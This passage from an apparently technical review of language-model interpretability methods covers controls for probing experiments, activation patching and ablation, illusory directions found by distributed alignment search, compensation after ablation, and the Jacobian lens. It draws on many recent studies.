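| 20 | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Butnaru and colleagues withdrew their first interpretation because grammar alone can produce most of the original result. They note, however, that accuracy at layer 4 was near chance (55.6%) when they scored each type of control separately, so the early layers may carry some information specific to causation.

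The control removes the evidence for a representation of indirect causation, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one. A useful next step would be to compare "caused the butter to melt" directly with "wanted the butter to melt", because the two have the same grammar. Butnaru and colleagues go further and argue that the model doesn't encode the distinction between direct and indirect causation. Their evidence is that in 29 of 30 sets, a sentence such as "Larry caused the car to stop" was closer in the model's activations to a description of direct causation than to one of indirect causation. But in their published example, the direct description has 6 words, like the original sentence, and the indirect one has 12, so this comparison also needs a control for length.

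Word choice can mislead a test as much as grammar can. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that superficial word choice causes the most failures in its tests at the middle layers, where it also becomes harder to decode which word the model read. A lexical control is therefore still necessary when a probe fails to identify the word.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) builds the lexical control into its pairs. Both sentences contain the same morally loaded verb, and only the context differs, as in the invented pair "She pushed the child into the road" and "She pushed the child out of the road". Individual words give a score of only 0.63, while a probe scored 0.85 on sentence constructions missing from its training data. This is good evidence that the probe does not rely on the verb, though it might still rely on combinations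 of other words.

A control can also leave one conclusion intact and change another. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) trained probes to separate emotional stories from neutral ones, using texts that, like those in *AIPsy-Affect*, contain no emotion words. The probes did this almost perfectly in all six models. Vividness was again a possible explanation, so Keeman wrote 24 neutral stories with similar sensory detail, length and sentence structure. The probe gave these an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional stories, so richer description doesn't explain its success. However, probes for identifying which of eight emotions a story conveyed scored between 1.1% and 6.6% lower on the stories without emotion words than on ordinary emotional text.

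Sometimes no single control can rule out all the likely explanations. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences like "I know who the man liked", where the object of "liked" appears earlier than usual. They trained a direction in the activations to transfer this structure into a similar sentence without it, then tested the direction on other constructions, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Successful transfer might mean that the model handles these constructions in the same way, that the direction affects any pair of words this far apart, or that the direction simply makes a full stop more likely.

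Boguraev and colleagues used one control for each possibility. The first, subject–verb agreement, connects words at a similar distance but has no displaced object. The second contrasts verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs like "liked", which need an object, so the possible next tokens are the same as in the main test. In single-clause sentences, transfer between the constructions of interest was significantly higher than transfer to either control at every position they tested.

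### Stories about causes

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that the story supports about 97% of the time, while the model's own yes-or-no answers were right about half the time. The probe might have been reacting to words like "cause", so they added wording controls. On 20 items in Qwen2.5-14B, they removed the causal verbs from stories in which one thing directly causes another, and the probe still accepted all of them. When they added a statement that a causes b to stories whose evidence contradicted it, the probe rejected all of them.

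Ding and Zhang describe these perfect scores as saturated by construction, which makes them less impressive. The probe did worse on an older set of stories, accepting 55% of those in which two things were only correlated. Ding and Zhang attribute this to the template, which didn't clearly distinguish a direct cause from a common cause.

They then wrote six stricter sets of 24 stories. Two sets describe a direct cause. The others describe a common cause or a mere correlation, or use causal wording that conflicts with the evidence. Some stories match in their surface statistics and differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. The probe was right on all six sets, but so were the model's answers. The results therefore support the claim that the probe follows the causal structure in these templates. They can't support the claim that the model encodes causal information missing from its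 answers, because the probe did no better than the answers on these stories.

The probe's perfect score also depended on its training data. When Ding and Zhang left both statistically matched sets out of that data, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 0.083, while the model's answers stayed perfect. They treat this as a limit on how well the probe generalises. A fixed probe direction can evidently fail on a new template that the model handles correctly.

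### Paraphrases

A paraphrase should leave r and y unchanged, so any change it causes gives a scale for judging the other controls. The paraphrase "cannot eat any nuts" lowered y by 0.2. If further paraphrases of Anna's allergy gave scores from 1.3 to 2.4, the 1.4 for "selling the nuts" would be within that range, and the fall of 0.6 would be weak evidence that the allergy itself matters.

Ding and Zhang wrote their questions in five ways, including a passive version, an indirect one and a Chinese translation, and trained a separate probe on Qwen2.5-7B for each version. Every probe scored at least 0.96, and its accuracy exceeded that of the model's answers by 0.26 to 0.46, so the gap doesn't depend on one particular wording.

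They also tested each probe on the other four versions, and average accuracy fell to 0.672. A probe trained on the passive version scored 0.938 on the indirect one but only 0.500, which is chance, on the original. Retraining the probe on each new paraphrase shows only whether the finding recurs. To check whether the same representation is responsible, an experimenter has to test the same direction on the new paraphrase. Here the evidence for a shared representation is much weaker than the evidence that the finding recurs.

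### Controls that remove the effect

Suppose the experimenter had used "who cannot eat any nuts" as the main control. The score falls by only 0.2, so the allergy seems not to matter. But the control also says that Anna can't eat nuts, and subtracting its score has removed the effect that the experiment was meant to find. This is overcontrol. If E is the effect of the property, s is the share of that effect that the control clause also produces, and W is the effect of all other differences, then:

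measured difference = (1 − s)E + W

If the control clause is a perfect paraphrase, s is 1 and only W remains. Partial overlap is harder to notice. For example, "who avoids nuts" might produce three-quarters of the effect, which would shrink a real effect of 0.4 to 0.1.

Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, give a real example with models that read both images and text. Each model chose which of two captions better matched an image. One caption was always correct. The other was a "stress" caption, which changed one aspect of the correct caption's meaning; a "lexical" caption, which reworded the correct one; or a random caption from another image. Zhao and colleagues recorded the activations just before the answer and measured how far each type of caption moved them from a reference state for the correct caption. They kept only the items on which the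 model rejected the stress caption in both caption orders, more than 9,000 per model.

| Model | Stress minus lexical | Stress minus random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0093 | −0.0016 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 0.0190 | −0.0156 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0381 | −0.0399 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.0681 | −0.0147 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.1293 | 0.0295 |

Changing a caption's meaning moved the activations further than rewording it (the lexical control) in all five models, but less than substituting a random caption in four of them. A random caption also conflicts with the image, usually in more ways, so it shares the property under test. Someone who used it as the only control might have concluded that conflict between caption and image has no special effect in most of these models. Zhao and colleagues sensibly treat the random caption as a general reference for mismatched captions and base their main claim on the lexical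 control.

The lexical control also has a weakness. When both captions are correct, neither is the better answer, so the activations may differ because the choice is harder. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted for word overlap and for the model's margin between the two answers, the difference stayed positive in every model, but in InternVL3-2B it fell from 0.0381 to 0.0105. This adjustment may overcontrol, because conflict with the image is part of what makes the choice easy. If the margin is a consequence of the property, adjusting for it also removes some of the property's effect. It is fairest to report the figures with and without the adjustment, as Zhao and colleagues do.

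The work on causation may contain a milder case. "The chef allowed the butter to melt" has the grammar that Butnaru and colleagues were looking for, but allowing something to happen is arguably an indirect way of causing it. "Wanted" and "watched" are cleaner controls, so it would help to report the results for each verb separately.

### Fixing the controls in advance

With this many reasonable controls, it is easy to run several and then find good reasons to prefer the one with the most interesting result. The experimenter can prevent this by settling the set beforehand:

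1. State the property in one sentence ("Anna cannot eat nuts") and list the other explanations for the model's answer.
2. Write controls for each explanation, in several wordings, with the same number of tokens where possible.
3. Ask people who don't know the hypothesis whether the property holds in each control.
4. Write down what each explanation predicts for each control, and choose the comparison that will decide the main claim.
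5. Save the prompts and their controls before running the model on the test set.
6. Report the raw score for every control as well as the differences.

The third step is the main protection against overcontrol. Five people checked each of 120 examples of the captions that Zhao and colleagues used. They judged that the reworded captions kept the original meaning in 96.7% of cases and that the stress captions changed it in 95.0%, but only 88.3% of the examples passed the check that a single factor had changed. Without such a check, the experimenter relies on their own judgement of what each clause means.

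For the fifth step, researchers can use a shared benchmark's counterfactuals instead of choosing their own. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that supplied a fixed counterfactual for every training, validation and test input. This makes the entries comparable, but any flaw in the counterfactuals affects all of them.

Experimenters will still think of new controls after seeing the results, and they should run them. Butnaru and colleagues corrected their own conclusion that way. Such controls belong in the report too, with a note that they were added after the first results.

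The set should also include a case in which the answer ought to change, to show that the test can detect a change. Mai and colleagues did this in a task where models read about two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. One group had 26 statements and the other 13, with the same proportion of good deeds in each. On average, nine models chose from the smaller group only 15% of the time. Four of the models also did this task and a similar one about companies with groups that had the same number of statements and the same proportion of good ones. Six of the eight selection rates were between 0.4 and 0.6, so a preference for particular names or details is unlikely to explain the main result. When the groups had the same number of statements but one had a higher proportion of good ones, seven of eight results favoured the better group. The models could therefore use proportions,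 but tended not to when one group had more statements.

Sometimes no available control changes only one thing. *Knowledge After Collapse* compares conversations that contain confident false claims with conversations that quote the same kind of claim and mark it as unverified. The second version changes the meaning and also adds a warning, so the paper draws conclusions only about the two changes together. To reduce the risk that a result depends on one phrasing, it also compares its standard way of contradicting the model with 12 others that people wrote independently, using the same 100 questions.

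Anna's example shows why it helps to write down the predictions. "Falls" means the explanation predicts a clear drop in y, and "holds" means it predicts little change.

| Reason for the "no" | "Partial to nuts" | "Dressed in red" | "Selling the nuts" | "Serving guests allergic to nuts" | "Cannot eat any nuts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna can't eat nuts | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Holds |
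| The prompt mentions nuts | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The prompt contains "allergic" | Falls | Falls | Falls | Holds | Falls |
| The prompt has an extra clause | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Observed fall in y | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

No single explanation fits every column. The mention of nuts explains the scores well for four of the controls but fails badly for "partial to nuts". Without that clause, it would have seemed to explain nearly everything, so the set should include a clause with the opposite meaning, even though that clause exaggerates the effect of the allergy. A better explanation is that this model tends to answer "no" whenever the prompt mentions nuts, unless Anna likes them, and that the allergy strengthens this tendency a little. The experimenter arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores, so it needs a test on new prompts.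 If it is right, y should be about 1.4 for "who is painting some nuts" and well below zero for "who is fond of nuts".

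## Replacing or removing the representation

Masking Anna's clause changes everything in the network that depends on it, so two high couplings fit a chain and a fork equally well. To tell a chain from a fork, the experimenter keeps the text unchanged and edits the activations.

### Four ways to edit an activation

The simplest edit copies a whole activation. With the "allergic" prompt as donor and the "partial" prompt as recipient, the steps are:

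1. Run the donor prompt and save its activation vector at one layer and one token.
2. Run the recipient prompt and overwrite its activation at the same layer and token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record y.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with landmarks. If replacing a component's activation on "The Colosseum is in" with its activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model answer "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

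This patch copies every concept in the vector at once. To change only one, we need a direction d of length 1 that represents it. The activation's coordinate along that direction is c = d·h. This is the probe's score apart from a change of scale, or the number underlying that score if the probe reports a probability. We can then set the coordinate to any target and leave everything at right angles to d as it was:

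h(edited) = h + (target − c) d

Patching one direction, ablating it and steering along it differ only in the target:

| Edit | Target | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one direction | The donor's coordinate | Sufficiency if the donor has the property, necessity if it lacks it |
| Zero ablation | 0 | Necessity |
| Mean ablation | The average coordinate on ordinary prompts | Necessity |
| Steering | c + λ, for a λ that the experimenter chooses | Sufficiency, but only weakly |

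Armstrong used mean ablation on the yes-or-no direction. Zero ablation can be more disruptive, because zero may be far from the coordinate's usual values. Suppose the coordinate is 9 for "allergic", 5 for "partial" and 7 on average. Mean ablation moves the "allergic" run from 9 to 7, halfway to its partner, but zero ablation moves it by 9, more than twice the distance to its partner. The answer might then change because the model has never processed such an activation, as probably happened when Kshirsagar put zeros into the chess model.

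Steering has the same problem, because the experimenter can make λ as large as they like, and a large enough λ may change the answer along directions the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) mentions patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, and finds that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the model's natural range. A coordinate copied from a real prompt is at least a value the model produces by itself, although its combination with the recipient's other coordinates may be new.

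### Copying the representation into the partner prompt

In the coupling example, y was 2.0 for the "allergic" prompt and −1.0 for the "partial" prompt, a gap of 3.0. Suppose we run the "partial" prompt but replace its "cannot eat nuts" coordinate with the one from the "allergic" run. Dividing the resulting rise in y by 3.0 gives the share of the gap that the representation carries. This is Guo and colleagues' normalised logit difference.

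If y rises to 1.7, the share is 2.7 / 3.0 = 90%, so changing this coordinate alone reproduces nearly the whole effect of changing the clause, as we would expect from a chain. If y rises only to −0.8, the share is 0.2 / 3.0, or about 7%, which is close to what we would expect from a fork.

The low figure could also mean that we patched the wrong place. We can test this by patching the whole activation at the same layer and token. If that gives 85%, the difference passes through this place but not through our direction. If it also gives 7%, hardly any of the difference passes through here, and we have learned little about the direction.

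The high figure needs a check too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that copying the last layer's output at the final token always transfers exactly 100% of the difference. This is true by construction, because the logits depend only on that output. Copying every token's activation at any one layer also transfers exactly 100%, provided the two prompts line up.

In layers close to the output, even a single direction may only represent "about to write 'no'". We can test this by changing the question from "Did she take it?" to "Did she turn it down?". A representation of "cannot eat nuts" should then make "yes" more likely, whereas a direction for writing "no" will still make "no" more likely.

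A patch in the opposite direction, from "partial" into "allergic", tests whether the representation is necessary. If y falls from 2.0 to −0.7, it is necessary for 90% of the difference. If y stays near 2.0 even though the first patch worked, the model probably has another way to produce "no".

### Emotion in speech models

Peng and Nuchged used this kind of patch to test whether speech models use the emotional information that a probe can decode. On average across ten conditions (five models, each with two collections of recordings), the models named the speaker's emotion correctly 47.4% of the time, while a linear decoder was correct 75.2% of the time using the activation at the same answer token.

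Donor and recipient were the matched clips described earlier, with the same actor, the same words and different emotions. Peng and Nuchged replaced four directions at once:

h(edited) = h(recipient) + P [h(donor) − h(recipient)]

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies within the four chosen directions. The experiment compared three sets of directions. The "readout" directions are those the output layer uses to score the answers A, B, C and D. The "decoded" directions lie outside the readout and were the most useful to a classifier for telling emotions apart. The third set was chosen at random from outside the readout. The edits were made one to four layers from the top of the network. The table shows, for five of the ten conditions, the proportion of answers that changed.

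| Model and recordings | Readout | Decoded | Random | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 36.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 33.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 11.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 27.4% |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 31.4% |

In all ten conditions, the readout patch changed a larger proportion of answers than the random patch, with a difference of between 0.0181 and 0.3631. For the decoded directions, the difference was at most 0.0206. Yet a decoder restricted to three of those directions identified the emotions of new speakers with 48% to 95% accuracy, so the directions contain information about emotion that has little influence on the answer.

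The readout result is less surprising, because those directions are so near the output that they feed almost directly into the scores for the four letters. A patch can also change the answer to something other than the donor's. In Phi-4-MM, the readout patch changed more answers than the random patch, but it did not detectably increase the number that switched to the donor's emotion. Counting the answers that follow the donor is therefore better than counting all changes.

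The decoded directions might have had a weak effect in some conditions because the edits were smaller. The decoded edit was smaller than the readout edit in five of the ten conditions, and in Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D it was only 0.40 times as large. Edit size can't explain the weak effect in Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, where the decoded edit was 2.23 times as large as the readout edit.

The last column also limits the conclusion. In every condition, patching the whole activation changed more answers than patching the readout did, and the difference was very large in Audio-Flamingo-3. The later layers must therefore respond to something outside the readout. Peng and Nuchged's result applies to the four directions they selected, and the models may use emotional information spread over many others.

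The patch's effect also depended on the layer. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, Peng and Nuchged repeated the patch at eight depths. At layer 20 the decoded directions moved answers towards the donor's emotion as often as the readout directions did, but the influence of the decoded directions had faded by layer 28, where they ran the main test. The patch at layer 20 also raised the logit of the donor's emotion by 0.190 more than the random patch did, which was rarely enough to change the answer. Counting only changed answers at a late layer would miss most of these effects.

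### Readability and causal effect during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun asks when in training a readable representation begins to affect the answer. Xun tests six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. There are four families of task, so the study has 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family. One family is a plain contrast between answers. The others add distracting cues, an expectation that the model must override, or related but incorrect patterns.

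Xun takes three measurements:

- Internal readability is how well a linear probe separates the two values of the target property, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Behavioural readability is how well the model's own answer score separates them, on the same scale. The answer score is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token.
- Causal effect is the average change e in the answer score when Xun steers along the probe's direction. To judge its size, Xun makes edits of the same length in random directions at the same place and calculates z = (e − average random effect) / (standard deviation of random effects).

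The probe scored at least 0.990 in every model from the first checkpoint onwards, but the models' answers lagged well behind. In the 12-billion-parameter model, behavioural readability rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, while in the 1-billion-parameter model it levelled off near 0.71. There was mostly no detectable causal effect, with z between −2 and 2 in 43 combinations of model and checkpoint.

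In four of the other five combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made it less likely. The only clear positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and it had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 tests, about two would fall outside this range by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence. The four negative results are more suggestive because they occur so close together.

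Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The study provides good evidence that they become readable, but almost no examples of them becoming causal, since no direction acquired a lasting, detectable effect. Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 units of one type, but that type includes only units that reached their milestones in the expected order, so the count can't test that order. No unit showed the reverse order, but the probe was already nearly perfect at the first checkpoint, which left little room for a causal effect to come earlier.

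As described earlier, Xun corrects for headroom by dividing the effect of a push of length 1 by C, the root mean square of the activation's component along the probe's direction. In the largest model, C grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so the same push went from about 26 times the component's typical size to less than half of it. Scaling the push to the gap between the two classes would make the checkpoints easier to compare. At the end of training, the measured effect in this model was about 0.002 logits, but random edits typically produced effects of about 0.033, so the effect's ratio to C mostly reflects noise.

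The null results with stronger pushes suggest that the probe's direction doesn't affect the models' output. If so, something else in the network must carry the information, because the larger models gave useful answers by the end of training. A probe looks for the direction that best separates the classes, and later layers may use a different one. Xun points out that editing several places, or training the direction on its effects, might still work.

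Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules in advance. The results neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the two main hypotheses, which concerned how the onset of control changes with model size and with training. A repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results. Xun also compared digital fingerprints of all the model files and found that a widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical weights under different labels. Studies of training should make this check, because duplicated checkpoints would look like a period in which nothing changed.

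### Activating a dormant pathway

An experimenter can train a direction to have the desired effect instead of taking one from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the direction d until patching along it makes the recipient give the donor's answer. Makelov and colleagues show that this can succeed even in a part of the network that the model doesn't use for the task.

They explain the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The third value carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

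Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as for an input of 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The two inputs differ in the first value, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch turns this difference into a change in the second value, which is normally dormant but affects the output.

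Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the giver, so the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record the position of the repeated name, that later heads read this record, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

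| Patch at the last token, layer 8 | Fall in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output, and a patch along one direction can rely on them. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, as we would expect if the rest of the direction were largely dormant.

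It is also possible that the MLP contains two genuine pathways that normally cancel out, and the patch disturbs only one. The mathematics is the same in both cases. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

The same effect may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by making a simple edit to a layer's weights, even when the fact did not seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to this kind of edit, so the edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

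### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such patches occur but object to the word "illusion". They think these patches reveal facts about the geometry of the network.

Wu and colleagues begin with the test that removes a direction's disconnected part, which is the part that can't affect the output. In the tiny network, the direction that carries the signal is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector at its reduced length transfers only 20% of the effect, so the test seems to reject the right direction too. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch transfers the whole effect. The illusory direction also passes, because removing its disconnected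 part leaves a vector on the same line. The 20% figure is therefore misleading, but Wu and colleagues are correct that the test can't identify the right direction in this network.

They next object that flipping only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. When they repeated the experiment, they also got about 4% for the MLP, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They add that a percentage fall in preference can make a trivial change look large. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. This is a problem when the original preference is small. Here it averaged about 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits, a substantial effect for one direction in one component.

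Wu and colleagues are more convincing about the experiments on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer. The experiments show that an effective direction exists, but they don't fairly test DAS with proper training and test sets.

The remaining disagreement is partly about which parts of a network count as natural units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is arbitrary in the tiny network, where rotating the hidden values makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, such a rotation would mix the MLP with other components, and they think there are good reasons to keep these separate. The patch of the whole MLP seems more relevant to me than either side's terminology for judging whether a representation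 drives the answer in normal use. It gives the layer exactly the activation it would have had under the other prompt, and the answer doesn't move towards that prompt's answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) constructs ground-truth labels for which interventions are misleading, then scores detection methods against those labels.

### Learned directions that outperform the whole activation

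Copying the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 reduced the preference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from replacing the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it, and why this happens so often with learned directions.

Let Δ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's activations, and let s be the sensitivity of the output score to movement in each direction (its gradient). When the changes are small:

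effect of the whole patch = s·Δ

effect of patching along d = (s·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole patch. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the other directions' effects add up to a negative number.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and s = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1, patching along the direction halfway between Δ and s has an effect of 1.207, and patching at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.207. If instead s = (0, 1), the output responds only to the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts, so the whole patch has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and the new s still has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

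For a single pair of prompts, the largest possible effect, as a multiple of the whole patch, depends only on the angle θ between Δ and s (provided it is less than 90°):

largest effect / whole effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The maximum is 1.207 times the effect of the whole patch at 45° and about 3.4 times at 80°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using film reviews. The maximum calculated from that angle was 3.14 times the effect of the whole patch, and DAS reached 3.0 times.

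On Arora and colleagues' CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Much of this lead seems to come from the training objective, so it isn't strong evidence that DAS isolates concepts cleanly. The objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the donor's answer even after the patch has matched the effect of the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

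An experimenter should therefore report the result of patching the whole activation at the same layer and token alongside the result for a learned direction. If the direction transfers 90% of Anna's difference and the whole activation transfers only 40%, the edit itself has produced at least part of that 90%. A fixed limit of 100% is a poor substitute for this comparison, because copying whole activations at two words of a sentence in Pythia-410m transferred about 120% of the difference without a learned direction.

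### Learned directions that fail on new words

DAS can also overfit, like any method that learns from examples. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested this with seven kinds of sentence in which a phrase appears away from its usual position. For example, a sentence can end after "The man knows who the teacher liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her".

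They trained DAS on some of these constructions and tested it on another, first with vocabulary from the training set and then with entirely different words. In Pythia-1B, the learned directions did not generalise to the new words. Patching whole activations, which involves no training, gave a consistent pattern with both vocabularies.

When Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to the output of the attention layers, they also measured a smaller effect than with plain patching, even with familiar words, and especially in the early and middle layers. Someone who relied on DAS would therefore have placed the mechanism too late in the network. The two methods agreed better on individual attention heads.

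The comparison slightly favours plain patching, which takes a fresh activation from each test sentence and trains nothing that could overfit. Its consistent results show that the same places in the network matter for new words, but not that a single direction does. The comparison still gives reason to be cautious about the transfer between constructions that Boguraev and colleagues reported, which relied on directions from DAS. Kumon and Yanaka note that the earlier tests of generalisation reused some of the same output words.

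To check their findings, Kumon and Yanaka amplified the three attention heads that patching had identified, a form of steering applied to components instead of a direction. Accuracy on the relevant sentences in the minimal-pair benchmark BLiMP improved or stayed the same. It also improved on several other kinds of grammar, so the heads' role probably extends beyond the constructions used to find them.

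### Compensation after an ablation

Patching can create an effect that is normally absent, but ablation can also mislead, by hiding the effect a component normally has. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that some later components of language models are usually inactive on a task but take over when an earlier component stops working. The answer then changes little, so the ablated component looks unimportant.

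This differs from ordinary redundancy, in which both components always contribute. Suppose y = 2.0 for Anna's "allergic" prompt, and we can divide it into contributions from a main attention head, a backup head in a later layer and the rest of the network. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Main head | Backup head | Rest | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Main head removed | 0 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
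| Main head removed, backup held at its original value | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The ordinary ablation lowers y by 0.6. If we also stop the backup from reacting, y falls by 2.0. The smaller figure measures how much the model depends on the main head, and the larger one measures how much that head was contributing before we removed it. The larger figure is usually more relevant to what drives the answer in normal use.

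We don't know in advance which component is the backup. One way to find it is to save the later components' outputs from the untouched run, then hold each one at its saved value in turn during the ablation. Tanyel and Ayvaz do something similar when they freeze the attention weights in later layers to measure how much of a patch's effect depends on them. The drawback is that holding parts of the network fixed creates combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

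A direction can also reappear after we ablate it. If we remove "cannot eat nuts" from the last token at one layer, a later attention layer may copy it back from the "cake" token. The same leakage weakened Armstrong's ablation at a single token. Because of this leakage, a null result from ablating in one place is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the representation.

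## Concepts that can be read but do not change the answer

Several 2026 studies read a concept from a model's activations and then edit it, which helps distinguish a representation the model doesn't use from an edit that missed its target. Some use the Jacobian lens, a new tool that turns an activation into a list of words.

### From an activation to words

Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled texts and isn't limited to one property. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it to logits as if it had come from the last layer. It works poorly in early layers, where the direction for a concept may differ from the direction that makes the model output the word for that concept.

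The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July 2026, corrects for this difference. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how fast each coordinate of the final-layer activation changes when we slightly change each coordinate of the middle-layer activation. It varies from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

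J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(middle layer, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before W. Each layer has its own J. The result ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model, on average, to say that word now or later. If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each word also has a direction in the middle layer, Jᵀu, where u is the word's row of W, so an experimenter can edit the activation along that direction.

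Because of the averaging, the lens shows concepts as well as answers the model is about to give. Suppose a direction for "cannot eat nuts" raises the logit of "allergy" by 1 in every prompt. It also raises the logit of "no" by 2 after "Did she take it?" and lowers it by 2 after "Did she turn it down?". Its average effect over the two questions is 1 on "allergy" and 0 on "no".

The same averaging can hide things that matter. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that for any direction v of length 1:

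length of Jv = (average size of v's effect) × (consistency over later positions) × (consistency across contexts)

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. If we count only the two logits in the example, the effect in each prompt has length √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 and the average effect has length 1, so the consistency across contexts is 0.45. A direction that the model uses differently in each context could have a large effect every time and barely show up in the lens's output.

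### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every token and left everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

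The "spider" direction might simply contain a little of "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model identifies the animal before it determines how many legs it has.

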